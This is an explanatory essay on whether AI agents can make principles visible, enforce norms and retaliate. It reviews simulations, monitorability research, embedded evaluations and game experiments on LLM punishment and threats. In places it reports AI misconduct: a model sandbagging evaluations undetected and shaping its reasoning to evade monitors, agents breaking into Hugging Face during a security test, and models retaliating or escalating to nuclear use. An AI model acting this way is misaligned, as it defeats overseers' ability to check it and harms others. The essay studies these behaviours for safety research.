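AI agents built on language models usually get their instructions in ordinary prose rather than code. In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) applies the theory of visible preferences to such agents. He asks whether a population of competing AI agents would keep providing for people if each could read the others' principles and refuse to deal with those that kept everything for themselves.

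### The farming game

Each agent manages a farm that grows barley or hops. In every round it plants a seed and meets a manager who grows the other crop. They make beer only if both agree to trade. Each manager then decides how much of its beer to send to humans and how much to invest in expansion. Some farms die in each round, and managers that have invested more are more likely to win one of the replacement farms. A new farm inherits the principles of the farm that won it.

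Sending beer to humans therefore slows a farm's growth, and selfish principles spread unless other agents hold them back. They can do so only by refusing to trade, which leaves the refuser without beer as well as the partner. No agent can attack another or take anything from it. The refuser has not been wronged either, since it rejects a partner for its principles about humans before the partner has done anything. This is closer to the hostility towards outsiders in Herold and Kuzmics's proof than to revenge.

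Refusal resembles revenge in that enforcers give up beer to avoid trading with certain types. In the mathematical version of the game, a farm accepts a trade if the beer it would get, worth 1, outweighs its dislike of the partner's type, and enforcers dislike some types by more than 1. The model can therefore help to show when a punitive taste survives despite the lost trades. But it doesn't involve deterrence, because the agents inherit their principles and never change them out of fear, so refusal works only by keeping farms with the wrong principles from growing.

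### Why simple enforcement unravels

Suppose each trade gives a farm 1 unit of beer, and farms that share send half of it to humans. Altruists share and will trade with anyone. A selfish farm that joins them invests 1 unit each round while each altruist invests 0.5, so selfish farms spread.

First-order enforcers share and refuse to trade with agents that don't. A selfish newcomer finds no one to trade with, but an altruist does exactly as well as the enforcers, because everyone it meets shares. Nobody checks whether a partner is an enforcer, so altruists can become common by chance. Once they make up more than half the population, a selfish farm that trades only with them invests more than the 0.5 that sharers invest.

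Adding a rule to refuse partners who don't enforce moves the problem up a level, because nobody checks whether farms follow the new rule. No finite number of levels is enough (Chassang, Proposition 1). A farm can always drop the highest rule in use without losing any trades, and selection then does nothing to stop other farms from dropping it too. The next rule down becomes the highest, and so on until farms can stop sharing. A wholly selfish population is stable, because a lone enforcer would refuse every partner and never grow, and a lone altruist would invest half as much as its neighbours.

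Proposition 2 closes this gap by having norm enforcers refuse to trade with anyone who lacks even one of their rules, including this one. Newcomers with weaker principles can then trade only with each other. If newcomers are a share ε of the population, they invest at most ε on average and norm enforcers invest 0.5(1 − ε), so the newcomers' share shrinks as long as it is below a third. Norm enforcers lose little by refusing newcomers, because they seldom meet one.

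### Repeated mutation

Proposition 2 covers a single small wave of newcomers. Chassang then considers a finite population in which every farm always has a small chance of changing type. He simplifies it to two types, norm enforcers and selfish farms, which never trade with each other. When sharers give away half, norm enforcers must make up more than two-thirds of the population to grow faster than selfish farms, which need only more than a third to grow faster than norm enforcers.

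If mutations are rare, the population is nearly always all of one type, and occasionally a single mutant's descendants take over. With N farms and a share s of output going to humans, the chances of a takeover are

- selfish mutant among norm enforcers: 1/(2 − s)^(N−1)
- norm enforcer among selfish farms: ((1 − s)/(2 − s))^(N−1)

With ten farms and half the output shared, the selfish mutant takes over about once in 38 attempts and the norm enforcer once in 19,683, so the first kind of takeover is 512 times as likely as the second. Over the long run, norm enforcers therefore hold the population for 1/513 of the time, or about 0.2 per cent (Proposition 3). Their disadvantage comes entirely from their generosity. If they gave nothing away, each type would hold the population half the time, because a refused trade harms both sides equally.

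Chassang assumes that mutations weaken a principle as often as they restore it. He thinks this is optimistic, because there are many more ways to weaken a principle than to rediscover it once it is gone.

The long-run outcome may also take a very long time to arrive. With 100 farms, the norm enforcers' share of the long run is practically zero, but by the same formula a single selfish farm would overcome 99 norm enforcers less than once in 10^17 attempts. If mutations really were rare, a large population of norm enforcers could last almost indefinitely, so Proposition 3 is a poor guide to how quickly such a norm would collapse.

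### Enforcement that relaxes in a minority

Norm enforcers lose because they keep sharing with humans and refusing trades even when there are too few of them to benefit. Pragmatic norm enforcers do this only while they are a large enough majority. When they are in the minority, they trade with everyone and send nothing to humans, as selfish farms do.

Proposition 4 gives conditions under which pragmatic enforcers hold the population for at least half of the long run. They can refuse outsiders only when they make up at least half the population, and can start sharing only at a higher proportion, which is two-thirds if they eventually share half their output. In Chassang's numerical example, they start sharing at 85 per cent and share in full from 95 per cent. With ten farms, these thresholds mean they hold the population about 99 per cent of the time, compared with 0.2 per cent for norm enforcers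 who never relax.

Pragmatic enforcers succeed partly because of how they are defined. In a selfish population they behave like everyone else, so selection cannot remove them, but humans gain nothing from them until chance makes them a majority again. A farm that pretended to be a pragmatic enforcer but never shared would do even better. The model rules this out by assuming that everyone can see everyone else's type.

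Relaxing would also be riskier in the deterrence game, because sparing undeterrable challengers there encourages others to become undeterrable. Chassang's selfish farms can't become undeterrable in response, so a pragmatic enforcer loses nothing by being known to give up when outnumbered. Agents that planned ahead might try to push the number of pragmatic enforcers below the threshold.

### The simulations

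Chassang also ran the game with AI agents whose decisions came from gpt-6-luna, an OpenAI language model. Each farm had a constitution, a list of up to ten short written principles that the model was given whenever it made a decision for that farm. Chassang made ten runs for each starting constitution, and each run had 100 farms and lasted 100 rounds.

All four starting constitutions required the farm to send at least half of its beer to humans and to avoid rotten seeds, which produce nothing. Altruists had no other principles. Enforcers also refused any partner who didn't commit to sending at least 40 per cent. Norm enforcers refused partners who had no trading restrictions or didn't require the same selectivity from others. Pragmatic enforcers had all these rules but sent only 30 per cent when their partner made no commitment to share. They accepted any partner who sent something if the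 average farm had sent less than 40 per cent in the previous round.

In each round, 40 farms died and new ones replaced them. Every farm revised its constitution after each round. Before each revision, there was a 25 per cent chance that the model would rewrite one of the ten slots from scratch, using only that farm's latest results. The constitution was the farm's only memory, so it also had to include what the farm had learned about which seeds grew best.

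The table gives averages over the ten runs, with standard errors in brackets. The alignment share is the percentage of all beer that went to humans.

| Starting constitution | Alignment share (%) | Successful trades (%) | Beer to humans | All beer produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9 (0.7) | 99.1 (0.1) | 2,371 (114) | 17,016 (34) |
| Enforcer | 21.6 (1.2) | 91.8 (0.4) | 3,412 (177) | 15,787 (72) |
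| Norm enforcer | 26.7 (1.9) | 76.3 (1.0) | 3,472 (246) | 13,034 (173) |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 33.0 (1.6) | 76.5 (1.0) | 4,334 (194) | 13,162 (182) |

Enforcement clearly helped. Enforcers sent humans 44 per cent more beer than altruists did, although they produced 7 per cent less. The case for adding the self-referring norm is much weaker. Norm enforcers gave a larger share than enforcers did, but the difference just misses statistical significance (p = 0.059), and they refused so many trades that humans got practically the same amount of beer (p = 0.86).

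Pragmatic enforcers sent about a quarter more beer to humans than either of the other enforcing types. Chassang puts the p-values at about 5 per cent, which is suggestive for ten runs. Pragmatic enforcers traded no more often than norm enforcers, so the gain came from sending humans a larger share of nearly the same output. Unlike the other types, they were also told the average share sent in the previous round, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of that information from the effect of the rules.

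Reruns with two weaker models gave similar results. In ten runs with Qwen3-8B, pragmatic enforcers sent 4,741 units to humans, norm enforcers 3,649, enforcers 3,473 and altruists 2,377. Chassang made only single runs with gpt-5-mini. Pragmatic enforcers again ranked first, but norm enforcers ranked above enforcers under one method of rewriting principles and below them under another.

No farms kept the promise in their constitution for long. In the last 20 rounds, the altruists, enforcers and norm enforcers sent only about 6 per cent of their beer to humans. Pragmatic enforcers sent a larger share throughout, but theirs declined too. Farms seldom dropped all mention of humans, but they weakened their commitments, made them conditional, or replaced them with advice about growth and seeds.

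Competition may not be the main reason for this decline. In any round, a principle had a 2.5 per cent chance of being rewritten. Even if sharing had no effect on growth, a line of farms would lose the principle within 100 rounds about 92 per cent of the time, unless a later revision restored it. Without a comparison run in which new farms went to managers at random, it is hard to tell how much of the decline came from competition and how much from rewriting.

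### Refusal outlasted sharing

Late in the runs, farms were sending humans very little but still refusing a considerable share of trades. Chassang concludes that refusal seems to outlast the sharing it was meant to protect. This is a worrying result for anyone thinking of giving AI agents a punitive rule for a good purpose, because the losses from punishment continued after most of the benefit had gone.

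He doesn't explain it, but there are at least two possible reasons. First, norm enforcers began with two rules for refusing partners and one for sharing, so random rewriting would more often leave them with a rule for refusing than with the one for sharing. Second, their last rule requires partners to be selective, so a farm surrounded by others with that rule loses trades if it drops its own, whether or not anyone still shares. Some refusals may also be misreadings. In the Qwen3-8B runs, about 14 per cent of trades failed even among farms that started as altruists, whose constitution gave them no reason to refuse anyone.

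Chassang compares his model with the attack of July 2026 in which OpenAI agents, during a security test, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents spread techniques and a mistaken view of their task through a shared message board, and one recruited hundreds of others. The reports do not describe agents gaining resources and making full copies of themselves, as the farms in his model do. Principles that spread by persuasion may not follow the same rules as those that spread by growth. Refusing to trade also has little force if a few firms control most production, since a large enough firm does not need partners.

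### What if partners misread the principles?

Every simulated farm could learn its partner's principles before trading. According to an appendix, it received a summary of whether the partner had committed to sharing, how much, and whether the partner restricted its own trade. A farm therefore could not mislead its partner with clever wording. No run tested what happens when principles are hidden.

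The theory can also cover mistakes. Suppose norm enforcers misjudge a rare selfish farm as one of their own with probability m, but always recognise each other. The selfish farm then invests m on average, while norm enforcers invest 1 − s, where s is the share that sharers give away. The norm holds as long as m is less than 1 − s, so enforcers must read other farms more accurately when sharers give away more. If sharers give away half, the norm holds as long as enforcers are fooled less than half the time. If they give away 80 per cent, it fails once enforcers are fooled more than one time in five.

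Enforcers also lose trades when they mistake each other for outsiders. If each wrongly refuses a fellow enforcer one time in ten, 19 per cent of trades between them fail. With half the output shared, a selfish farm then needs to fool them only about 41 per cent of the time.

A more serious difficulty is that managers decide how much beer to send after they have traded. In the simulations, the model is given the same constitution again then, so the principles its partner read also guide its decision. Outside the simulations, an agent could show its partner one set of principles and act on another.

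### What a published constitution proves

Chassang names observability as the most important of his strong assumptions. He notes that Anthropic has published a detailed constitution for its Claude models, but it may be hard to check whether a model applies it to every important decision. Checking could also require a company to reveal trade secrets.

Published constitutions also work differently from those in the farming game. Lawfare explains that developers use such documents in training, for example to produce practice material or to grade a model's behaviour. The model's decisions depend on what it learned, which may not match the text. A trading partner who reads the document learns what the developer wanted, but an operator who builds an agent on the model can add instructions that the partner never sees.

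Outsiders can test a model's behaviour directly. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) describes an audit of 27 models through their public interfaces. The auditors put ten scenarios to each model in 21 wordings and asked it to choose between principles twice, reversing the order of the options the second time. An early Llama 3 model chose the same principle both times in only half the cases, while a Claude Opus model did so in 97 per cent. A consistent answer is some evidence of a stable disposition, but it doesn't show why the model gives that answer or whether it would act on the same principle when it had something to lose.

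Developers can run much more extensive tests. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8 adhered well to its constitution and that its written reasoning accurately reflected what it then did. In July it reported particularly high adherence for Claude Opus 5. But models often recognise that they are being tested. In June Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 had significant awareness of this, which it didn't always put into words. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique, notes that the evaluators came largely from the same family of models, so their agreement might reflect shared assumptions. It argues that some of the card's conclusions are overconfident but doesn't claim that the model is unsafe.

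Vengefulness would be especially hard to detect with tests. A vengeful agent may behave like any other until someone wrongs it, so a test has to stage a convincing wrong. If the agent recognizes that the wrong is staged, its restraint is weak evidence that it isn't vengeful.

### Reading a model's reasoning

The most direct evidence about a model's motives is its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before it answers or acts. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) sets out the conditions for this text to be useful to an overseer. The model must need the text for difficult reasoning, people must be able to read it, and it must reflect the computation that produced the answer. A monitor must also be able to spot harmful plans in it, and do so better than by watching actions alone.

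Each condition needs its own tests. To look for hidden messages, for instance, researchers can reword the reasoning without changing its apparent meaning and see whether the model's performance drops. A drop means the exact wording carried information that a reader would miss. Davies and Bearman found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each published some of the relevant evidence by October 2026, but none had covered all five conditions. Most of the results came from private evaluations, which outsiders would struggle to repeat.

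An agent's written reasoning also became less reliable as evidence during 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reports that the model can control its written reasoning better than its predecessor could and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being caught. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text, and Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor overall, but OpenAI still concluded that auditors need methods that go beyond reading the chain of thought. If an agent can shape its visible reasoning, showing that reasoning to a rival would prove little, just as an angry face proves little when a person can put it on at will.

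### Access from the inside

Some outside researchers began to get closer access in November 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models and safeguards. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff would spend four months inside OpenAI. They would investigate whether training rewards a model for subverting its developer's control, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether anyone reading the model's reasoning would notice it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

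This is a real improvement on earlier practice. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), testing often covered only the final version of a model, shortly before release. But OpenAI keeps considerable control. Under the terms thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say publicly where these limits have weakened its conclusions.

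Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told reporters that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

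Even full access would not give agents what Chassang's farms have. Apollo's four questions concern subversion of the developer, so a model could pass all four and still be disposed to punish a trading partner who cheated it. An assessment also takes weeks or months and covers a model, whereas a partner needs to know before each deal about a particular agent with its own instructions and memory.

Chassang suggests that agents could instead base their dealings on choices they have seen others make. This would suit a norm of sharing, because a farm shares or fails to share in every round. It would suit a threat of revenge less well, because a successful threat is never carried out, so other agents have no revenge to observe.

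## Do language models retaliate, and does it deter?

Visible revenge is rare, so researchers can stage wrongs in games and watch how language models respond. These games can show whether a model retaliates when it has nothing to gain, and whether its opponents behave better because they expect retaliation. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 provide evidence on one of these questions, but few do on both.

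### Retaliation that pays for itself

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models made 31,949 moves, against one another and against simple programs. If both players cooperated, each got 3 points, and if both defected, each got 1. If only one defected, it got 5 and the other got 0. The models were told to score as many points as possible, and they knew the fixed probability that a match would end after each round.

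The table compares gpt-4o-mini with Gemini 2.5 Flash. "Forgives" means that the model cooperated again straight after its opponent had exploited it.

| Chance that the match ends after each round | gpt-4o-mini cooperates | gpt-4o-mini forgives | Gemini cooperates | Gemini forgives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87.6% | 15.5% | 85.2% | 3.4% |
| 25% | 87.1% | 18.5% | 76.8% | 1.7% |
| 75% | 95.7% | 16.7% | 2.2% | 0% |

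Both models usually retaliated. In a separate tournament, Claude 3 Haiku forgave 63 per cent of the time, gpt-4o-mini 47 per cent and Gemini 9 per cent.

None of this shows that the models would give up points for revenge. Defecting always scores more in the current round, so a purely selfish player would also stop cooperating with someone who had just exploited it. When matches were likely to end after one round, Gemini defected almost every time, whether or not anyone had wronged it. gpt-4o-mini still retaliated, but only in five cases. Matches also ended at random, so there was no announced last round in which to look for revenge.

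Gemini seemed to cooperate more when retaliation could do it more harm. If an opponent answers one defection by defecting for the rest of the match, defecting gains 2 points now and loses 2 in every later round. It therefore raises the expected score only if the chance of the match ending is above 50 per cent per round. Gemini cooperated in most of its moves when that chance was 25 per cent and in hardly any when it was 75 per cent. Explaining one decision to cooperate, it wrote that its opponent would probably retaliate if it defected. gpt-4o-mini cooperated most when retaliation could do it the least harm, so the expectation of retaliation doesn't explain its behaviour.

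An opponent's harshness did not make Gemini cooperate more when Gemini couldn't see it beforehand. The program Grim Trigger never forgives a defection, while Win-Stay, Lose-Shift changes its move after a bad result, so it sometimes returns to cooperation. When a match had a 10 per cent chance of ending after each round, Gemini cooperated in 70 per cent of its moves against Grim Trigger and 79 per cent against Win-Stay, Lose-Shift. Gemini could discover Grim Trigger's rule only by defecting, and after that Grim Trigger always defected, so Gemini had no reason to cooperate.

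Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so some of the differences may be luck. The models are also several generations old.

### Punishment with nothing to gain

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Outraged AI*, used a game in which punishing brings no later benefit. One player divides 30 points with another while the model watches. The model has 10 points of its own and can take away everything the divider kept by giving up between 0 and 9 of them, depending on the round. Every round involves new players, so the model can't build a reputation by punishing.

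The experiment used GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 in the summer of 2025. Each model played 1,017 characters, whose ages, sexes and scores on psychological questionnaires matched those of 1,017 human participants.

All four models punished more often than people did. o3-mini's odds of punishing were about 12 times the human odds, and DeepSeek-R1's were about 45 times. People punished more as the split became more unequal, but the models reacted almost as strongly to a split of 16–14 as to one of 20–10. The number of points a player had to give up to punish affected the models' decisions less than people's, and GPT-3.5 punished more as that number rose. Over the 60 rounds, a player that punished every unequal split would give up 225 of its 600 points.

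An experiment that made the model a bystander in a game gives clear evidence that some models will punish at their own expense when they have nothing to gain within the game. It isn't evidence of revenge, because the model had lost nothing. It also can't show deterrence, because the experimenters had fixed every split in advance, so the threat of punishment couldn't change them.

Liu and colleagues also found that models punished more when asked to rate their feelings before deciding. They argue that something like an emotion guided the choice and that patterns copied from training data can't explain the result. But such patterns could explain it, because people who have just described their outrage often act on it, in life and in fiction, so the question about feelings may itself have cued the models to punish. The study also gave each model a human character to play, which makes this explanation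 more plausible.

*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested models in the ultimatum game. The researchers offered them every possible share below half of several sums, in some cases after inducing an emotion. Inducing sadness or disgust made most models refuse more offers. Psychologists have reported the same effects in people, and *Sparks of Rationality* suggests that the models may have learned the pattern from accounts of this much-studied game. The researchers set the offers themselves, so a refusal could not lead a proposer to offer more.

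### Sanctions in groups

In a public goods game, members pay into a fund that benefits everyone, but each does better by letting the others pay. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) describes a version in which models choose each round between a group whose members can pay to punish one another and a group without punishment. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) reports that conventional models in this experiment contributed between 69 and 94 per cent, while reasoning models from OpenAI's o1 and o3 series contributed between 27 and 63 per cent. The reasoning models also wrote out arguments for free-riding.

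These figures are weak evidence about deterrence because the models chose their own group. Those that joined the group with punishment may already have been more willing to contribute.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compares a game with and without punishment, using models of several sizes. Punishment slightly lowered contributions at every model size, although it usually raises them in people. The models didn't seem to retaliate, whereas people in Nikiforakis's experiment sometimes did. The correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it dealt in the next was between −0.13 and +0.12.

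The models gave their decisions as free text, which a program then converted into numbers, and errors in that step could hide a weak tendency to retaliate. Still, the models showed little sign of retaliating here, where it would have lost them points, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, where it gained them points.

### Threats in a simulated nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The side that escalated further usually gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

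The models made 285 conditional threats ("if you do this, I will do that"). The opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of them (27 per cent). Payne concludes that threats failed more often than they succeeded.

The 27 per cent figure doesn't quite support this. Without a comparison to turns when nobody made a threat, we can't tell whether it is higher or lower than usual. It also counts a threat as a failure if the opponent stayed at the same level, even though a threat meant to prevent escalation has worked if the opponent would otherwise have escalated.

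GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats and often did less than it had threatened. Claude made 34 and followed through more reliably. Opponents learned to discount GPT-5.2's warnings and take Claude's seriously. Yet they de-escalated after 27 per cent of GPT-5.2's threats and 29 per cent of Claude's. Claude's credibility therefore gave it little immediate advantage, though 34 threats are too few to rule out a moderate one.

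Opponents also rarely backed down after a model used nuclear weapons. In Payne's detailed count, they de-escalated after 4 of 28 such turns, or 14 per cent, although his main text gives 18 per cent. No model made a concession in any game. The most conciliatory action any model took was to return its forces to their starting positions.

The models' readiness to retaliate may not have been vengeful. Backing down meant losing territory, so retaliation could be a sound strategy. The instructions also encouraged it. In one scenario, they stated that weakness would make allies defect, and they described one of the two leaders as dramatic, with a doctrine of massive retaliation.

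No model faced the decision that troubled Kavka, whether to retaliate once deterrence had failed and nothing remained to be saved. A side that had lost by a knockout got no further move. In one of the twelve games with a deadline that both sides knew, GPT-5.2 used a nuclear weapon on the final turn after writing that there was "no future turn to recover". But whoever held more territory at the deadline would win, so it still had something to gain, and the strike won it the game.

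When models played against copies of themselves, mutual credibility led to opposite results. Two copies of Claude rated each other as highly credible, used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn and finished the game in seven. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, but played for 40 turns without using any. With one game each, this is only an illustration, but it fits the theory that credibility deters an opponent only if the opponent believes attacking will make it worse off.

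### Telling revenge from its imitations

A model may retaliate because it calculates that retaliating will benefit it, because it imitates what people do in similar situations, or because its instructions tell it to. An experimenter can rule out calculation by using a single encounter in which punishing lowers the model's score and can't affect anyone's later behaviour. The game that Liu and colleagues used meets these conditions, but the prisoner's dilemma tournaments and the nuclear crises do not.

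In Friedman and Singh's model, avengers do less harm when revenge takes more of their own payoff. A language model that punishes nearly every unequal split, almost regardless of how much it must give up, therefore looks more like an agent following a punitive rule than one with a taste for revenge.

To test whether a model punishes out of obedience, the experimenter has to remove any assigned character and change the instructions. If the model punishes when told to defend its honour but stops when told only to earn points, the first instruction probably caused the punishment. If it punishes under both instructions, and even when told not to, obedience is a poor explanation.

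Imitation is harder to rule out, because the human writing used to train models includes accounts of revenge and of the experiments on it. Researchers need situations without a well-known human result. For example, two agents could share a queue for computing time, and one could delete the other's job. The victim could then give up some of its own computing time to delay the culprit. In other runs, it would have the same option to delay an innocent agent, or a culprit who had deleted someone else's job. A vengeful agent should punish most when it is the victim and the target is the culprit. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) includes games in which the punisher is a victim and others in which it is a bystander, so researchers could start from its prompts.

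An experimenter could also take away the ordinary means of punishment. An agent that only follows a rule about deductions would stop there, while one that wanted revenge might give the culprit bad advice or pay for another chance to harm it. This test would not completely rule out imitation, but a model that consistently acted like an avenger in new situations would be just as dangerous to provoke even if it were only imitating one.

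A model's stated reasons are only weak evidence of its motive. Payne and Alloui-Cros asked for an explanation before every move and argue that writing it was part of making the decision. In the tournament where matches had a 75 per cent chance of ending each round, Gemini once calculated that a match would last four rounds on average, when the right answer was 1.33. It then cooperated, which it almost never did in that tournament. The mistake probably influenced the move, but other explanations may still be incomplete or false. A model might also write angrily because angry writing is common in such situations.

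Researchers could test whether a model's explanation affects its choice by editing the explanation before the model chooses. If a model writes that it must retaliate to stop its opponent from cheating again, they could replace this with a statement that the opponent has left for good. If the model then doesn't retaliate, its motive was probably strategic.

### A test with visible tempers

None of these experiments varied how clearly an opponent could see a punitive disposition while keeping everything else the same. Payne came closest, since each side read a profile of the opposing leader. But each profile always belonged to the same state, with the same army and arsenal, so we can't isolate the profile's effect. Chassang's simulation didn't vary visibility either.

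The deterrence game would make a simple test. One model plays the challenger and another the defender, and they meet only once. Half of the defenders retaliate at their own expense if the challenger seizes the prize, and the other half give way. The challenger knows these proportions and sees a label saying which kind of defender it faces. The experimenter varies how often the label is right and tells the challenger. A challenger that cares only about its own payoff should stay away when the chance of retaliation is above two in three, which gives these predictions:

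| Accuracy of the label | Challenger's best choice | Vengeful defender earns | Meek defender earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | Always seize | −3 | 0 |
| 60% | Always seize | −3 | 0 |
| 80% | Spare those labelled vengeful | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| 100% | Spare those labelled vengeful | 4 | 0 |

The experimenter should label some defenders vengeful even though the challenger knows they cannot retaliate. If challengers spare these defenders too, they are reacting to the word rather than to the harm they expect. Another group's label could say that they retaliate because a fixed rule makes them, which would test whether a taste for revenge deters better than a rule. Finally, the experimenter could let defenders write their own labels. Meek defenders would then have a reason to pose as vengeful, and the experiment would show how soon challengers stopped believing them.

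## How AI systems might become vengeful, and proposals to prevent it

A model that retaliates in an experiment usually learned to do so in training. In a 2023 report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton describe four ways training might make an AI system spiteful or vengeful, even if its developer doesn't want that. Spite might work as a commitment device, harming others might directly raise the system's score, the system might copy spiteful behaviour from people, or it might generalise badly from something harmless.

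### Revenge that other learners can detect

An agent might play the defender in the deterrence game many times during training. Against a fixed program that always seizes the prize, retaliating only lowers the agent's score, so training removes any tendency to retaliate. Retaliating can raise its score only if challengers can find out that it retaliates, for example by reading its code or learning from its past behaviour, and then change what they do. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore expects training to produce preferences about other agents more readily when agents can observe one another's preferences.

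How fast challengers learn also matters. Over 100 matches against the same challenger, a vengeful defender loses 3 per match until the challenger learns to stay away, and keeps 4 per match after that. It does better than a meek defender if the challenger learns within 57 matches. But the defender is learning too, and each early loss makes it slightly less likely to retaliate, so it may become meek before the challenger learns to stay away.

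Most training does not include challengers of this kind. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, write that developers train today's agents as if other agents were a fixed part of the environment. When the researchers instead trained several language models together with standard reinforcement learning, which strengthens actions that lead to higher scores, the models became greedy in every game. Simply training agents together therefore seems more likely to produce selfishness than revenge.

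Piche and colleagues then used Advantage Alignment, which accounts for the other player's learning. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out for a player than expected. Ordinary training strengthens actions that have a positive advantage for the agent. Advantage Alignment adds a second term, which multiplies the other player's advantage from the current action by the agent's own recent advantages.

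Suppose an agent has recently done 2 points worse than expected, and the second term has a weight of one half. It now considers an action that would leave it 0.5 worse off and the other player 2 worse off. Ignoring the discount for older rounds, the action's training signal is

−0.5 + ½ × (−2) × (−2) = 1.5

Training therefore encourages the action, even though the action harms both players. If the agent had recently done 2 points better than expected, the signal would be −2.5, and training would discourage the same action. Agents trained with this method cooperated but punished greedy players. When Piche and colleagues stopped training one of these agents and trained a greedy learner against it, the learner moved towards cooperation.

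This is close to the commitment route, since punishment benefits the punisher by changing what another learner does. But the experiment doesn't show that the agents wanted to harm anyone. The same training could produce a model that follows a rule, one that calculates the effect of punishment, or one that wants to punish for its own sake.

Toughness can benefit an agent in the same way. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) reports on a version of Chicken in which one agent learned to influence how its opponent learned. Early in training, this agent began to swerve much less often, and its opponent learned to give way. This depended on the opponent learning, since a fixed opponent would have kept colliding with it.

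Opponents may also adapt within a single match. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and Nasser, 2026), models trained against varied partners learned to work out whom they were facing and respond accordingly. This made them vulnerable to extortion, but they ended up cooperating because each could put pressure on the other. Training against varied partners may therefore be enough to produce the adaptable opponents that a vengeful agent needs.

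Researchers have also begun to train models specifically to bargain. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) describes training a small model (4 billion parameters) to negotiate for someone else by reasoning about the other side's hidden preferences. The conditions for the commitment route exist in research, but these papers don't show that developers use such training on a large scale.

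### Harm as a way to win

Harming others can benefit an agent even when no one observes it, if the harm directly raises the agent's score. Suppose an agent can give up 1 point to make a rival lose 3. This lowers its reward if training rewards its own total, but raises its reward by 2 if training rewards its lead over a single rival. The benefit shrinks with more competitors, as it did in Huck and Oechssler's small groups, and the agent gains on the average of the others only if there are fewer than four competitors, including itself. If only the top scorer survives, however, harming the leader can help the agent in a group of any size.

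In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) think evolution plausibly selected for vengefulness, aggression and spite towards outsiders in humans. They argue that competitive training could select for the same traits in AI systems, especially if developers select agents by relative performance or give them directly opposed goals. However, rewarding an agent for its lead over rivals favours general spite more directly than revenge, because it gives the agent a reason to harm every rival, including those that have done nothing to it.

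A training method can compare scores without rewarding harm. GRPO, a common method, has a model answer the same question several times and reinforces the answers that score above average. One answer cannot lower another's score, so the comparison does not reward hostility. Piche and colleagues use a version for games that compares an agent's result in one game with its own results in other games that started the same way, not with its opponent's score. Training on zero-sum games does reward harm, because an opponent's loss is the agent's gain.

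Hammond and colleagues list as an open question whether agents rewarded for relative performance become more prone to conflict than agents rewarded for absolute performance. They also describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in which language models played a cooperation game over several generations and later agents could inherit successful strategies. Under the same selection process, Claude models cooperated about 80 to 90 per cent of the time throughout, GPT-4 models started at around 70 per cent and declined, and Gemini models often cooperated less than 60 per cent of the time. The experiment measured cooperation, not revenge, and the models are now old.

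### Learning revenge from people

Current methods clearly meet the conditions for learning vengefulness from people. Language models learn from human writing, and developers often then adjust them using human feedback. If the people in this material retaliate even when it does them no good, a model that imitates them accurately will do so too. This may be why the models in Liu and colleagues' experiment punished unequal splits so readily.

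A model may also learn spite from the choices of people who aren't spiteful. Negotiators often overestimate how far their interests conflict, a mistake called the fixed-pie error. Someone who believes that he loses a dollar for every dollar the other side gains will turn down deals that would benefit both. A model that sees only his choices might conclude that he dislikes other people's gains. Clifton points out that inferring preferences is especially hard when several people interact, because a person's choices also depend on what he believes about the others.

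A model could learn vengefulness from people even if its opponents don't know about it or adapt to it, so the vengefulness might not benefit the model. Later training might remove it if taking revenge lowers the model's score, but only if that training includes situations that provoke revenge.

### Punishments that training never triggers

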